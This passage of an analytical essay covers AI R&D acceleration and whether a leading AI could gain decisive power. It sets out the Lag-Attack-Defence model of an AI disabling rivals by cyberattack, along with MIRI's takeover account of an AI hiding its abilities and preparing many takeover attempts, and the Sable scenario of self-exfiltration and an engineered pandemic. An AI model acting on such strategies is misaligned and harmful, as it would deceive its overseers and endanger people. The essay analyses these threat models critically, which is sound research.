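Only weeks later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), this meant AI was helping scientists design, train, debug and improve the next models. That is a loose use of the term, because AI could help a great deal with each of those jobs without making the whole process much faster, if experiments still took as long or good ideas became harder to find. Things may also have changed since October, or his interview may have been worded less carefully than a safety report.

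The most independent evidence comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's work. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

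METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists several reasons for caution. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does.

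METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident faster growth in computing power did not explain it and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Anthropic said the redactions covered information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If so, Anthropic believes it knows useful things its rivals don't, and its real lead may be larger than its lead in public scores.

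Speed matters less for this work if AI can't tell which experiments are worth doing. Anthropic tested this too, by comparing Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human's judgement 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent by April 2026, according to The Next Web. Choosing one step is easier than directing a project for months, but research consists largely of such choices. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR said that Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe they posed was low.

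If Anthropic had really doubled its pace and Google had not, Anthropic would gain a month of old-pace progress on Google every month. Public scores don't clearly show such a gain. In October, Google was closer to the top of Epoch's index than at any time since February. Claude Fable 5.2 then scored above the trend, but Bogaart and colleagues cautioned that this was only one data point.

### Forecasts for 2027

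METR's estimate had a large effect on the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. In August, the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had reported only slightly shorter timelines than before. At that time Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave a 50 per cent chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. The group defines this as roughly the point at which a company would rather have AI researchers alone than the world's best human researchers without any AI.

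By November, all the forecasters in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) thought this would probably happen in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down a lot. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

To reach that result, they took the doubling of the pace that METR had reported, removed the part that METR attributed to other causes, and concluded that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the chance of so large an effect by November 2026 had been less than 4 per cent. They then projected the speedup forward in several ways.

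| What the forecasters projected | When a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| AI's "research taste", meaning its skill at choosing research directions, at its recent rate of improvement | July or September 2027 |
| How much staff say AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| The extra research speed gained with each point on Epoch's index | July or December 2027 |
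| The group's full model, keeping only the runs that match a 1.7-fold effect in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The methods agree fairly well, but they aren't independent. Most depend on data from one company, and the full model's date depends directly on METR's estimate, which the forecasters named as their biggest reason for changing their minds. METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration of only 1.3 times. Self-reports have also often been wrong, because people tend to overestimate how much time a tool saves them. A forecast that moves by a year or more after one assessment could move back after another.

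Several of the simple projections could also be too cautious, because they leave out the further acceleration that automation would bring. But a deliberate slowdown had also become more likely by the end of November. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) lists reports that Anthropic had delayed training its next model over concerns about safety and self-improvement, and that OpenAI had joined Anthropic's call for a slower pace without making specific commitments.

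### Why beating people on tests is not the same as surpassing humanity

Even the most advanced AI in these forecasts would only be better than top experts, which is a lower bar than being stronger than humanity as a whole. Tests give a model one task at a time, but humanity does billions of things at once, so the number of AIs matters as well as their skill. Stewart (2026), in the October 8 issue of *The Epoch Brief*, reported an upper estimate that nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist, or about one for every four people. But that estimate assumes the agents run on cheap models, which are much weaker than the models that prove theorems. The strongest models take more computing power to run, so there would be fewer agents using them.

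Epoch's index doesn't settle the question either, because it ranks models against one another, and no point on its scale corresponds to a person, a company or a civilisation. Ratios between scores also have no meaning, so a model that scores 174 is not 16 per cent more capable than one that scores 150. The benchmarks are also of mixed quality. In October, Epoch reviewed eight of them, found one sound and three flawed, and could not get enough information to judge the other four.

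Much of humanity's strength also lies outside what a test could measure. People own the factories, power stations and data centres, command the armies, and run institutions that other people obey. A model that outscored every engineer would still run on computers that its developer could switch off. How intelligent a model is and how far intelligence alone could overcome such disadvantages are separate questions.

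People can also use AI to protect themselves from AI. Cotra compares this to the police, who need cars to catch criminals in cars. People could face the strongest AI with help from the second- and third-strongest, which might be nearly as capable if the lead is only a few months. If the lead is very large, their help would be worth little, and in Cotra's words, people might have to rely "entirely on *Claude* to protect ourselves from Claude". A larger lead therefore also widens the human–AI gap, provided the other AIs would have been willing to help.

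Test scores can also make AI look weaker than it is, because the strongest models don't appear in public rankings. And an AI might not need to surpass humanity at everything. If it were far better than people at AI research but worse at most other things, its developer could use it to develop the skills it lacked.

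## When a leading AI can shut out its rivals

An AI that wanted to keep its lead permanently would have to disable its rivals before they could protect themselves. Whether a three-month lead is long enough depends on how quickly the AI can attack and how quickly its rivals can build defences. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein turned this comparison into the Lag-Attack-Defence model, in a draft they put online for comment. No published version seems to have followed.

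### The Lag-Attack-Defence model

The model has two AIs that want power, and one starts before the other. Each goes through a takeoff, which ends when it pursues its goals by itself and can plan an attack or a defence. An attack is any action that permanently disempowers a rival whose defence isn't ready. For example, the leader might break into its rival's computers and delete every copy of it.

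Let T be the length of a takeoff, L the lag between the start of one takeoff and the start of the other, A the time it takes to plan and carry out an attack, and D the time it takes to plan and carry out a defence. Counting from the start of the leader's takeoff, the leader can strike at T + A, and the follower's defence is ready at L + T + D. The leader wins if its attack comes first:

T + A < L + T + D, which simplifies to A < L + D

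Takeoff time doesn't affect the result because both AIs go through it. A one-week takeoff and a ten-year takeoff give the same result if the lag, the attack time and the defence time are the same. If attacking and defending take equally long, any lead is enough for the leader to shut out the follower. The follower survives only if defending itself takes less time than the leader's attack, by more than the length of the lag.

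Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein work through two examples in which all three durations are uncertain and follow bell curves. They don't give units, but days are convenient.

In one example, the lag (L) averages 60 days, an attack (A) 6 days and a defence (D) 3 days, so the leader's margin, L + D − A, averages 57 days. The standard deviations are 3, 1 and 1 days respectively, which gives the margin a standard deviation of √(3² + 1² + 1²), or about 3.3 days. The average margin is about 17 times its standard deviation, so a single winner is practically certain. The leader would typically finish its attack 54 days before the follower could start on a defence.

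In the other example, the lag averages 15 days, an attack takes 30 days on average and a defence takes 3. The margin therefore averages 15 + 3 − 30 = −12 days, so the follower is safe an average of 12 days before the attack comes. If the standard deviations are 3, 3 and 1 days, the margin's standard deviation is about 4.4 days. The leader wins only if the margin reaches zero, which is 2.75 standard deviations above its average and has a probability of about 0.003.

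Both results are clear-cut because the spreads are narrow. Nobody could predict the length of an attack by a superhuman AI to within a few days. If the standard deviation of the 30-day attack were 15 days instead of 3, the leader's chance of winning would rise from 0.003 to about 0.22.

People who don't want to estimate the durations in days can rank them instead. The leader is sure to win if either the lag or the defence time is longer than the attack time, which is true in four of the six possible orders. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine someone who expects a lag of months, an attack lasting days and a defence that takes about half as long as the attack, and who gives those four orders a total probability of 92 per cent. The chance of a single winner could be higher still, because the lag and the defence time can add up to more than the attack time even when each is shorter.

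### How long an attack or a defence would take

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively expect attacks to be faster than defences, mainly because of research on cybersecurity. Suppose a computer system has 100 flaws, and the attacker has found one at random. If the defender has fixed one at random, there is a 1 per cent chance that it is the flaw the attacker found. If the defender has fixed 95, the chance rises to 95 per cent. Attackers therefore have the advantage when both sides have invested little, but defenders may have it when both have invested a lot. Developers could fix their systems' flaws before a takeoff begins, which would give a future defender a head start.

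Beren Millidge thinks a cyberattack would be the quickest way to stop competitors. A leader that got into a rival lab's computers could delete its models or introduce small errors that slowed its research without anyone noticing. Winning political influence or buying up all the chips would probably take longer than the few months a leader has in a close race.

Attack and defence times also depend on the AIs' resources and skill. Suppose an attack takes 100 days, a defence takes 50 and the lag is 51, so the leader wins by one day. If a shortage of computing power made both attack and defence take 50% longer, the attack would take 150 days, but the follower would be safe after 51 + 75 = 126. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, who think several AIs would be safer for humans than one, therefore suggest limiting the resources AIs can use.

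By the same arithmetic, the follower is worse off when AIs get faster but the lag stays the same, because both AIs can do more during the lag. In the example with a 15-day lag, if better AIs could attack and defend in half the time, the attack would take 15 days. The follower would need 15 + 1.5 = 16.5 days to be safe, so the leader would win more often than not.

### What changes when the assumptions go

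The basic model rests on eight simplifying assumptions. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein worked out what happens without the first four in the table and discussed the other four more briefly.

| Assumption | What changes without it |
|---|---|
| Only the leader can attack, and only the follower can defend | Very little. An attack by the follower would succeed only if L + A < D, and the leader might strike first |
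| Each AI acts as soon as it can | The leader attacks only if it expects to gain by it |
| Both AIs know which is ahead | Both become more likely to defend, because either might be about to come under attack |
| There are only two AIs | The leader has to beat every rival and divide its resources among the attacks |
| An attack always beats an unfinished defence and never beats a finished one | The outcome depends on how capable each AI is, as well as on timing |
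| There is only one round | An AI that survives one attack may face another, or launch its own |
| Neither AI knows what the other has decided | A follower that can see an attack coming will defend itself |
| The AIs can't bargain | The leader may prefer a deal if it would gain a lot from trade |

Suppose a leading AI values victory at 100, leaving its rivals alone at 60 and a failed attack at 0. Attacking is then worthwhile only if its chance of victory is above 60 per cent. If a failed attack left it no worse off than not attacking, any chance of victory would be enough. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect most AIs to value victory far more than sharing the world, so they think a leader would usually attack unless failure would leave it much worse off.

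More rivals make failure more likely and probably worse for the leader, since the survivors can retaliate. If the results are independent, a leader with a 90 per cent chance against each of five rivals has only a 59 per cent chance of beating all five, just below the 60 per cent it needs. But the results may not be independent. If all five rivals relied on the same software, one undiscovered flaw could let the leader into all of them, and its chance of beating all five might be close to 90 per cent.

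The course of the takeoff starts to matter if timing alone doesn't decide the result. In an example from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, an AI takes nine months to get from human level to the point where it mostly drives its own improvement, and three more to become strongly superintelligent. A leader six months ahead becomes strongly superintelligent in month 12, while the follower won't mostly drive its own improvement until month 15. In the basic model, this capability gap helps the leader only if it shortens the attack or lengthens the defence. But it could help a great deal if a more capable attacker is more likely to win.

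Bargaining might prevent the fight, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein doubt that AIs would reach a deal. Each AI may hide its capabilities, and the leader could accept concessions from the follower and attack anyway. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein uses a bargaining model for conflicts between AI and humanity and thinks similar problems are especially likely there. The Lag-Attack-Defence model doesn't fit those conflicts because humans have no takeoff and so no lag.

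### How self-improvement changes a lead

The same lead is worth more when AI is improving faster, and self-improvement could change the speed of improvement itself. A simple equation covers the main possibilities:

dC/dt = kC^r

Here C is capability, k sets the overall speed, and r determines how the speed of improvement changes as capability grows. If r = 1, an AI that is twice as capable improves twice as fast, so growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. Each doubling takes less time than the last if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1.

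Suppose a follower's capability grows along the same curve as the leader's, but some months later. If r = 1, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's is always 2^(lag / doubling time). With a doubling time of six months, a three-month lag gives a ratio of 2^0.5, or about 1.4. With a doubling time of one week, the same lag spans 13 doublings, so the ratio is 2^13, or about 8,000.

For other values of r, the ratio changes over time. The table is for a three-month lead, with both AIs starting at a capability of 1 and k equal to 1 per year.

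| Time since the leader started | Ratio if r = 0.5 | Ratio if r = 1 | Ratio if r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.27 | 1.28 | 1.33 |
| 6 months | 1.23 | 1.28 | 1.50 |
| 9 months | 1.21 | 1.28 | 2.00 |
| 11 months | 1.20 | 1.28 | 4.00 |
| 10 years | 1.04 | 1.28 | No meaningful value |

When r = 0.5, the ratio shrinks towards 1, although the absolute difference in capability keeps growing. When r = 2, the ratio grows faster and faster, and the leader's capability would become infinite after 12 months. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field takes such infinities literally. Such a curve can still be a good description of part of an AI's growth, until some limit makes it wrong.

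Whatever the ratio r, the follower reaches the leader's present level three months later, so the leader has until then to use its current advantage. If an attack needs a much more capable AI than a defence does, a ratio of 1.2 may never be enough for an attack to succeed. At a ratio of 8,000, the leader might finish an attack before the follower noticed anything.

The table also depends on k being the same for both AIs. If the leader has more computing power or better researchers, it may improve faster at every level, and its lead can then grow even when r = 1. Suppose two AIs start out equally capable, and one doubles its capability every six months and the other every eight. After two years the faster one is twice as capable as the other, and after four years it is four times as capable. A follower that improved faster than the leader would catch up in the same way.

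Ratios like these need a sensible measure of C. Ord illustrates the problem with chess, where strength has improved roughly linearly over time on the Elo rating scale, but exponentially when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. An AI that can do the work of 8,000 times as many researchers has a clear advantage in research, but it is not 8,000 times as good at everything.

### Whether returns to AI research diminish

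Millidge thinks r is probably below 1. The scaling laws that relate a model's errors to the resources spent on training are power laws, so each further reduction in error takes far more resources than the last. Algorithms have also improved by a roughly constant percentage a year while the number of people working on them grew quickly, which suggests that improving them is getting harder.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, accept that ideas get harder to find. They argue that this might not slow AI down once AI does the research, because every improvement would also increase the number of researchers. Their model uses an equation from the economics of innovation:

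dC/dt = (a constant) × E^λ × C^(1 − β)

E is the amount of research effort, λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The analysis uses λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which are averages over three areas of AI research.

If the number of researchers stays fixed, the rate of progress is proportional to C^(1 − 1.01), or C^(−0.01). Capability then grows in almost a straight line, and each doubling takes about twice as long as the one before. If AIs do all the research and their effort grows in proportion to C, the exponent becomes 1 + 1.40 − 1.01 = 1.39. This exponent is r in the growth equation. Chan and colleagues instead use r for λ/β, which also has to be above 1 for progress to accelerate. The same estimates are therefore consistent with Millidge's view of human research but also predict an explosion after full automation.

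With an exponent of 1.39, each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the last. Chan and colleagues start from a doubling time of 4.5 months and find that progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. If a follower fully automated its research three months after the leader, the ratio between them would rise from about 1.6 in month 3 to about 10 in month 17.

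These estimates are very uncertain. In two of the three areas, the 90 per cent range for λ/β includes values below 1, and one range extends down to 0.38. The data use the number of authors on papers to measure research effort, which is a poor guide to how much work they did. Computing power also grew quickly over the same years, so some of the progress credited to better ideas may have come from more chips, in which case the true value would be lower. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training run, and including them could raise the value.

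A value of λ above 1 is also surprising, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress. The usual economic model doesn't allow this, because researchers get in one another's way. Setting λ to 1 and leaving β at 1.01 would give an exponent of 0.99, and the three-month lead would stay almost constant. Refitting β to the data would probably raise the exponent, but small changes in the parameters can still move it from one side of 1 to the other.

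Counting researchers may be the wrong approach. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that the standard model treats research as a single quantity, which implies that enough first-year computer science students would outdo the best AI researcher alive. The paper instead distinguishes more efficient AI, which provides more automated researchers for the same computing power, from more capable AI, which can do research tasks that earlier AIs could not. If a leader had only made its AI more efficient, it might have millions of mediocre researchers, and a follower with a few excellent ones could still make the key discovery.

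The number of automated researchers could be large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens, or pieces of text, in a day, and that a human researcher's daily work corresponds to about 500,000 tokens. That gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. The estimate assumes that the AIs are as good as human experts and cost no more to run than today's. Nobody knows how well a model based on thousands of human researchers applies to 20 million artificial ones.

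*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) relies less on the exact value of r. The computing power available for running AI was growing about 2.5 times a year, and the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year. Together these trends would multiply AI research effort by 25 every year, whereas human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent. Growth that fast could bring rapid progress for years even if returns diminished. But part of the growth comes from new hardware, which followers can also buy. If both developers' capability grew 25-fold every year, a three-month lead would make the leader only 25^(1/4), or about 2.2, times as capable as the follower.

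*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) found that researchers are divided over this, and that many reject the idea of an intelligence explosion. The available data can't settle the question, because no developer has fully automated its research yet.

### Training runs, experiments and chips

Millidge also doubts a runaway because self-improvement would take too long. Even if returns don't diminish, the leader gets far ahead only if its capability doubles in much less time than its lead. In the classic scenario, an AI might improve itself within hours or even seconds, because people assumed it would think at the speed of a computer chip, which performs billions of simple operations a second. Today's models produce at most a few thousand tokens a second. Training a successor takes another three to six months, so a leader three months ahead would be about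 one generation ahead.

A one-generation lead could still be a big advantage if each generation were a big improvement. If capability grew eightfold with every three-month training run, a leader would be eight times as capable as a follower one run behind. A three-month lead would give the same ratio if capability doubled every month.

The length of each round limits how explosive growth can get. Ord calls this length the generation time, the time it takes to use one AI to make the next improvement. He takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AIs design computer chips and run on the chips they design. If the first doubling in speed takes two years, the next takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. But if every round takes at least a month, for example, at most 48 rounds fit into four years,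 and capability stays finite however much each round adds.

Ord thinks a minimum generation time is very likely. Growth would speed up while AI was taking over more of the research, then continue at a fast but steady exponential rate, and finally level off near some limit. A lead would become more valuable at first and less valuable later. If the doubling time fell from six months to one month and stayed there for a while, a three-month lead would grow from a ratio of 1.4 to 8, then shrink towards 1 as the leader approached the limit and the follower caught up.

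The leader would therefore have only so long to act, although that might be long enough if the limit were very high. The limit might also apply to only one way of building AI, in which case a follower with a different design could overtake a leader that was stuck.

Developers may be able to shorten the rounds. Chan and colleagues suggest improving the same model repeatedly instead of training a new one each time. More efficient training would also shorten each run. Millidge grants that an AI might learn new skills as it worked, or improve the software around the model in much less time than a training run takes. Ord expects those software improvements to run out quickly if the model stays the same. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) adds that a bigger gain in one generation doesn't necessarily make the next generation come sooner, and that checking whether changes work may take more resources.

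Hardware is harder to speed up, since new chips, power stations and data centres take months or years to build. Software can improve without them, but researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data available suggest that better software alone can't produce an explosion. It might if small experiments are a good enough guide to large models. Chan and colleagues regard the evidence as mixed. A shortage of computing power would slow every developer but favour the one with the most, often the leader.

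Millidge considers all this only a weak reason to expect no runaway. He warns that people may be imagining an AI that automates today's AI companies, but a real one might improve in ways no company uses now.

### When a lead grows without an attack

A leader might win without a decisive attack. Millidge compares this to strategy games such as *Civilization*, in which a bigger empire's extra land supports more cities and soldiers, who capture more land. At some point the largest player can't lose. Large human organisations eventually suffer from slow communication and employees who pursue their own interests. An AI made up of copies with the same goals might have much less of this trouble, so it could keep growing for longer.

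The games go differently with several human players, because the weaker ones see what is happening and join forces against the leader. Millidge expects AIs to do the same unless growth is extremely fast. If capabilities add up, two followers can together outmatch a leader that is 1.4 times as capable as each of them, but it would take more than 8,000 followers to outmatch one that is 8,000 times as capable. A coalition therefore has to form before the lead gets too big, when the followers may still be more worried about each other than about the leader.

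### Theft, imitation and intervention by states

Followers can copy some of the leader's work. A rival that stole the leader's model would shorten its lag to the time it needed to get the model running. If capability doubled every week and this took two weeks, the ratio of the leader's capability to the rival's would fall from about 8,000 to 4. The ratio would start to rise again if the rival had less computing power than the leader, unless the rival could keep stealing new models.

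The leader's methods can also leak through published papers, careless remarks and employees who change jobs. Bostrom expected a superintelligent AI to keep secrets better than a company does, because its parts would all share its goals and have no reason to betray it. He also thought rivals that learned the leader's method might need a long time to switch to it. In a student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) replies that rivals may not need the leader's secrets, because much of the underlying science is public and they could make similar discoveries themselves. Rivals also need only a breakthrough big enough to resist the leader, which usually takes less time than learning to dominate everyone.

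Wu's main example is the atomic bomb. Scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and the first bomb test was in July 1945. The United States then had the only nuclear weapons but didn't take control of the world. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, with help from spies. This is a good example of a lead that closed, but closing it took four years. An AI whose capability doubled every week would go through about 200 doublings in that time, and no rival could safely be that far behind. The United States also chose not to use its advantage, but a government's choice is weak evidence of whether an AI would hold back.

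Imitators can narrow a lead only if they copy faster than the leader advances. If developers of open-weight models still take the same few months to match the best closed models while progress speeds up, their models will fall further behind in capability even though the time lag hasn't grown.

States may step in before a lead becomes decisive. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider the case in which the United States seems about to get powerful AI well before other countries. They think a small initial lead might compound into a much larger one, but they doubt that it would make conquest possible, because an attacker would still have to reduce the expected damage from retaliation, including nuclear retaliation, to a level it could accept. Rival governments that feared for their countries' survival might attack before they knew whether the leader could conquer them,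 even at some risk of nuclear war. Damaging the leader's data centres could be enough to close the gap, even if they didn't win the conflict.

A government could also slow down its own developers. Chan and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider limiting how much AI capabilities may increase in a given period, and prepare ways to pause particular research in data centres. If every developer had to take at least six months over each doubling, a developer three months ahead of another on the same path would be at most about 1.4 times as capable. A limit that applied only to the leader would let the others catch up or overtake it. Governments would need to know what companies were doing internally, because a leader would use its best systems there first. Chan and colleagues also warn that a government could misuse such powers to slow every company except one it favoured, whose lead would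 then grow.

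## Whether greater intelligence brings greater power

Comparisons of attack and defence times assume that a leading AI could attack at all. To do so, it would need some control over things outside its own computers, such as money, laboratories, weapons and people who do what it asks. Intelligence might help it gain that control, but people who think carefully about AI disagree about how much.

### The route from intelligence to power

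*The Problem*, from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, describes how an AI would gain power, starting with its speed. Transistors can switch millions of times faster than neurons, so MIRI treats a superintelligent AI as at least equivalent to a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed. They would do about two hundred years of work each week.

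An AI that wanted more researchers could run more copies of itself instead of hiring people. Giving it ten times the computing power is sometimes just a matter of connecting ten times as many chips. The copies would then develop new technology. MIRI expects the AI to win a war with humanity because it would have better technology, just as a modern army would beat one from the eleventh century. Until its weapons were ready, the AI would hide its abilities or make itself indispensable. It could also prepare many takeover attempts at once, only one of which would have to work.

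MIRI concedes that research takes longer than the thinking alone, because new technology needs physical tests. A car that goes a hundred times faster doesn't make grocery shopping a hundred times faster. Suppose a weapon would take human engineers five years, four for thinking and one for testing. An AI that thinks ten thousand times faster would finish the thinking in three and a half hours, but testing would still take a year, so it would complete the project only about five times as fast as the engineers.

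A fast-thinking AI could do better by testing less. MIRI compares web developers, who try out several designs a day, with the designers of space probes, who plan carefully and simulate because every real test is expensive. The AI would approach every project the way the probe designers do. It might also prefer to work with tiny machines or engineered microbes, which can run experiments much faster than anything on a human scale. If it cut the year of testing to five weeks, it would be about fifty times as fast as the engineers, which is still a huge advantage but far less than ten thousand times.

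Preparing many takeover attempts also gives people more chances to discover one. If each of twenty attempts had a 5 per cent chance of success, independently of the others, the AI would have a 64 per cent chance that at least one worked. But if people also had a 10 per cent chance of discovering each attempt in advance, they would have an 88 per cent chance of discovering at least one. The AI's prospects would then depend on how people responded to the discovery.

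Jakub Kraus (2025) makes a similar point in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* about the takeover story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the story, an AI called Sable steals a copy of its own weights (the numbers that make up the model), gains access to biology labs and starts a pandemic. Kraus replies that "intelligence is not the same as power" and that people could make each obstacle Sable gets past harder to overcome. Companies could guard the weights better, labs could tighten their security, and cheap AI models could read everything a stronger model writes.

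Kraus also doubts that people would be as careless as they are in the story. Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis when its training ends, yet its developer does no real safety testing and nobody suspects an AI of causing the plague. By the time a real AI helped prove the hypothesis in 2026, a British government institute was already testing how well leading models could attack computer networks. Kraus was right that people would be more careful, although testing a model is much easier than stopping it.

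### Power that comes from office and trust

People who expect an AI takeover often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many domains. Critics have objected that this would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. A narrower definition, such as skill with abstract ideas, avoids this result, but this kind of intelligence doesn't seem to bring much power. Physicists don't run the world, and Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, although having many people like him helped Britain build an empire.

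The critics argue that power comes mostly from getting many people to cooperate. A president is powerful because hundreds of millions of people accept the government's authority, and an AI doesn't gain that sort of authority by getting better at coding. They therefore expect automated companies to beat everyone else through ordinary competition, rather than a single AI to outwit the world.

If intelligence is defined by what an agent achieves, the comparison should be between agents who start with the same resources. Stalin had an army and a secret police, so his achievements are weak evidence of his intelligence. Capability in Hanson's sense needs the same correction because it includes money and allies, which makes a more capable AI more powerful almost by definition. The main disagreement is over whether an AI that started with only its intelligence could acquire such resources.

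The examples are also consistent with intelligence being necessary for power but not sufficient. Leaders are rarely the cleverest people in their countries, but it is hard to imagine someone with an IQ of 70 winning a presidential election. Charisma, ambition and luck matter as well, and AIs might have some of these advantages too. An AI could also talk to every voter individually, which no human candidate can do.

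Automated companies are not very reassuring either. If AIs ran the most profitable companies, they would control money, factories and staff without having outwitted anyone. This would probably take years, so there would be more time for governments to set conditions than in MIRI's account. But governments would have to be willing to use that time, even while the companies were making people richer.

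### What intelligence is worth among humans

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts that humans are powerful because of their individual intelligence. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, an average American who can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's advantage comes from knowledge that other people built up over generations, and from the banks and communications that help strangers work together. By this argument, an AI as clever as one human would gain little power from its intelligence alone.

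An AI can read much of what humanity has written, so it would start with far more knowledge than Alice did. Grace accepts this, and her best guess is that AIs will be better than people at absorbing information and coordinating. But Bob also benefits from his place in society. He can own property, earn wages and sue. If AIs can't, the income from their work goes to their owners, and people can decide how much access to allow them.

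Grace finds that intelligence makes a modest difference even among people with the same opportunities. She cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, or at most about $620 a point. If that rate held at any level, an AI a thousand points above average would earn $620,000 a year more than a typical person, which is too little to bring great power. A million copies would together earn $620 billion a year more than a million typical people. These figures are only illustrative, because IQ has no meaning at that level and a million new workers would drive down their own pay. But they suggest that an AI might gain more power from being easy to copy than from being intelligent.

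The usual reply is that humans span too narrow a range of intelligence to be a good sample. Suppose intelligence accounts for 10 per cent of the variation in power among people, and everything else for 90 per cent. If intelligence varied ten times as widely and each point of intelligence still mattered as much, its contribution to the variance would be a hundred times as large, because variance grows with the square of the spread. Intelligence would then account for 1,000 parts out of 1,090, or 92 per cent.

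Grace denies that humans are so alike. In chess, the best and worst human players are about 2,000 points apart on the Elo scale, while amateurs are perhaps 400 to 2,800 points above random play. Computers reached amateur level in the 1950s but didn't beat the world champion until 1997. This suggests that the human range is wide and that AI could take decades to cross it. But in Go, MIRI says, AI took one year to get from losing every match against the weakest professionals to winning every match against the best. Human chess ratings also reflect years of practice, so they exaggerate how much people's brains differ.

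The calculation also depends on each point mattering as much as the last, and Grace points out that some tasks leave little room for improvement. No amount of intelligence helps a player beat a competent opponent at tic-tac-toe, and a superhuman AI probably couldn't forecast the weather much further ahead than people can. But in contests such as war and politics, a small advantage over an opponent can decide the result, so this limit probably wouldn't protect humans much.

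The size of an AI's advantage also depends on whether a task needs one excellent mind or a lot of work. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them. An AI slightly cleverer than von Neumann couldn't have built the bomb alone either. But when a mathematical problem is too hard for any human, adding more people doesn't help, so the first AI that can solve it is ahead of everyone even if it is only slightly better than the best mathematician. AI's recent proofs are therefore weaker evidence about its power than they seem. An AI that wanted to take over would need to find other tasks in which one good idea can achieve more than the work of a hundred thousand people.

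### Whether an AI needs a society

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, go further than Grace and argue that intelligence is social by nature. Past leaps in intelligence, they write, came from new ways of thinking together, not from better individual brains. Language let each generation build on what the last one knew. A Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding what the whole system did for the economy, so the system was in that sense cleverer than the scribe. They therefore consider the idea of one godlike mind "almost certainly wrong" and expect the next leap to come from billions of people and AIs working together, with institutions that let AIs check one another.

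Their evidence from AI itself comes from their earlier experiment on reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. Models such as DeepSeek-R1 simulated debates between different points of view as they reasoned, although nobody had trained them to do so. When the researchers prompted for more of this debate and amplified it, they found that the debate helped make the models more accurate on hard problems.

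This is good evidence that debate improves reasoning. But the whole debate took place inside one model, so it is poor evidence that AIs need humans to debate with. Evans and colleagues also describe agents that copy themselves, give the copies different subtasks and combine the results. If intelligence needs a society, an AI may be able to form one from its own copies. The copies could share memories directly and wouldn't need to sleep, negotiate pay or learn one another's languages.

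A society of copies might still be worse than a human one in some ways. People know different things because they have led different lives, whereas copies of one model might all make the same mistake. The copies would also lack knowledge that people pass on by working together and never write down. These problems would keep humans useful for a while, but an AI could reduce them by training each copy differently and giving it its own experience. Evans and colleagues say that humans will remain involved, but their argument about intelligence doesn't show that AIs would need them.

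### Conquest by small forces

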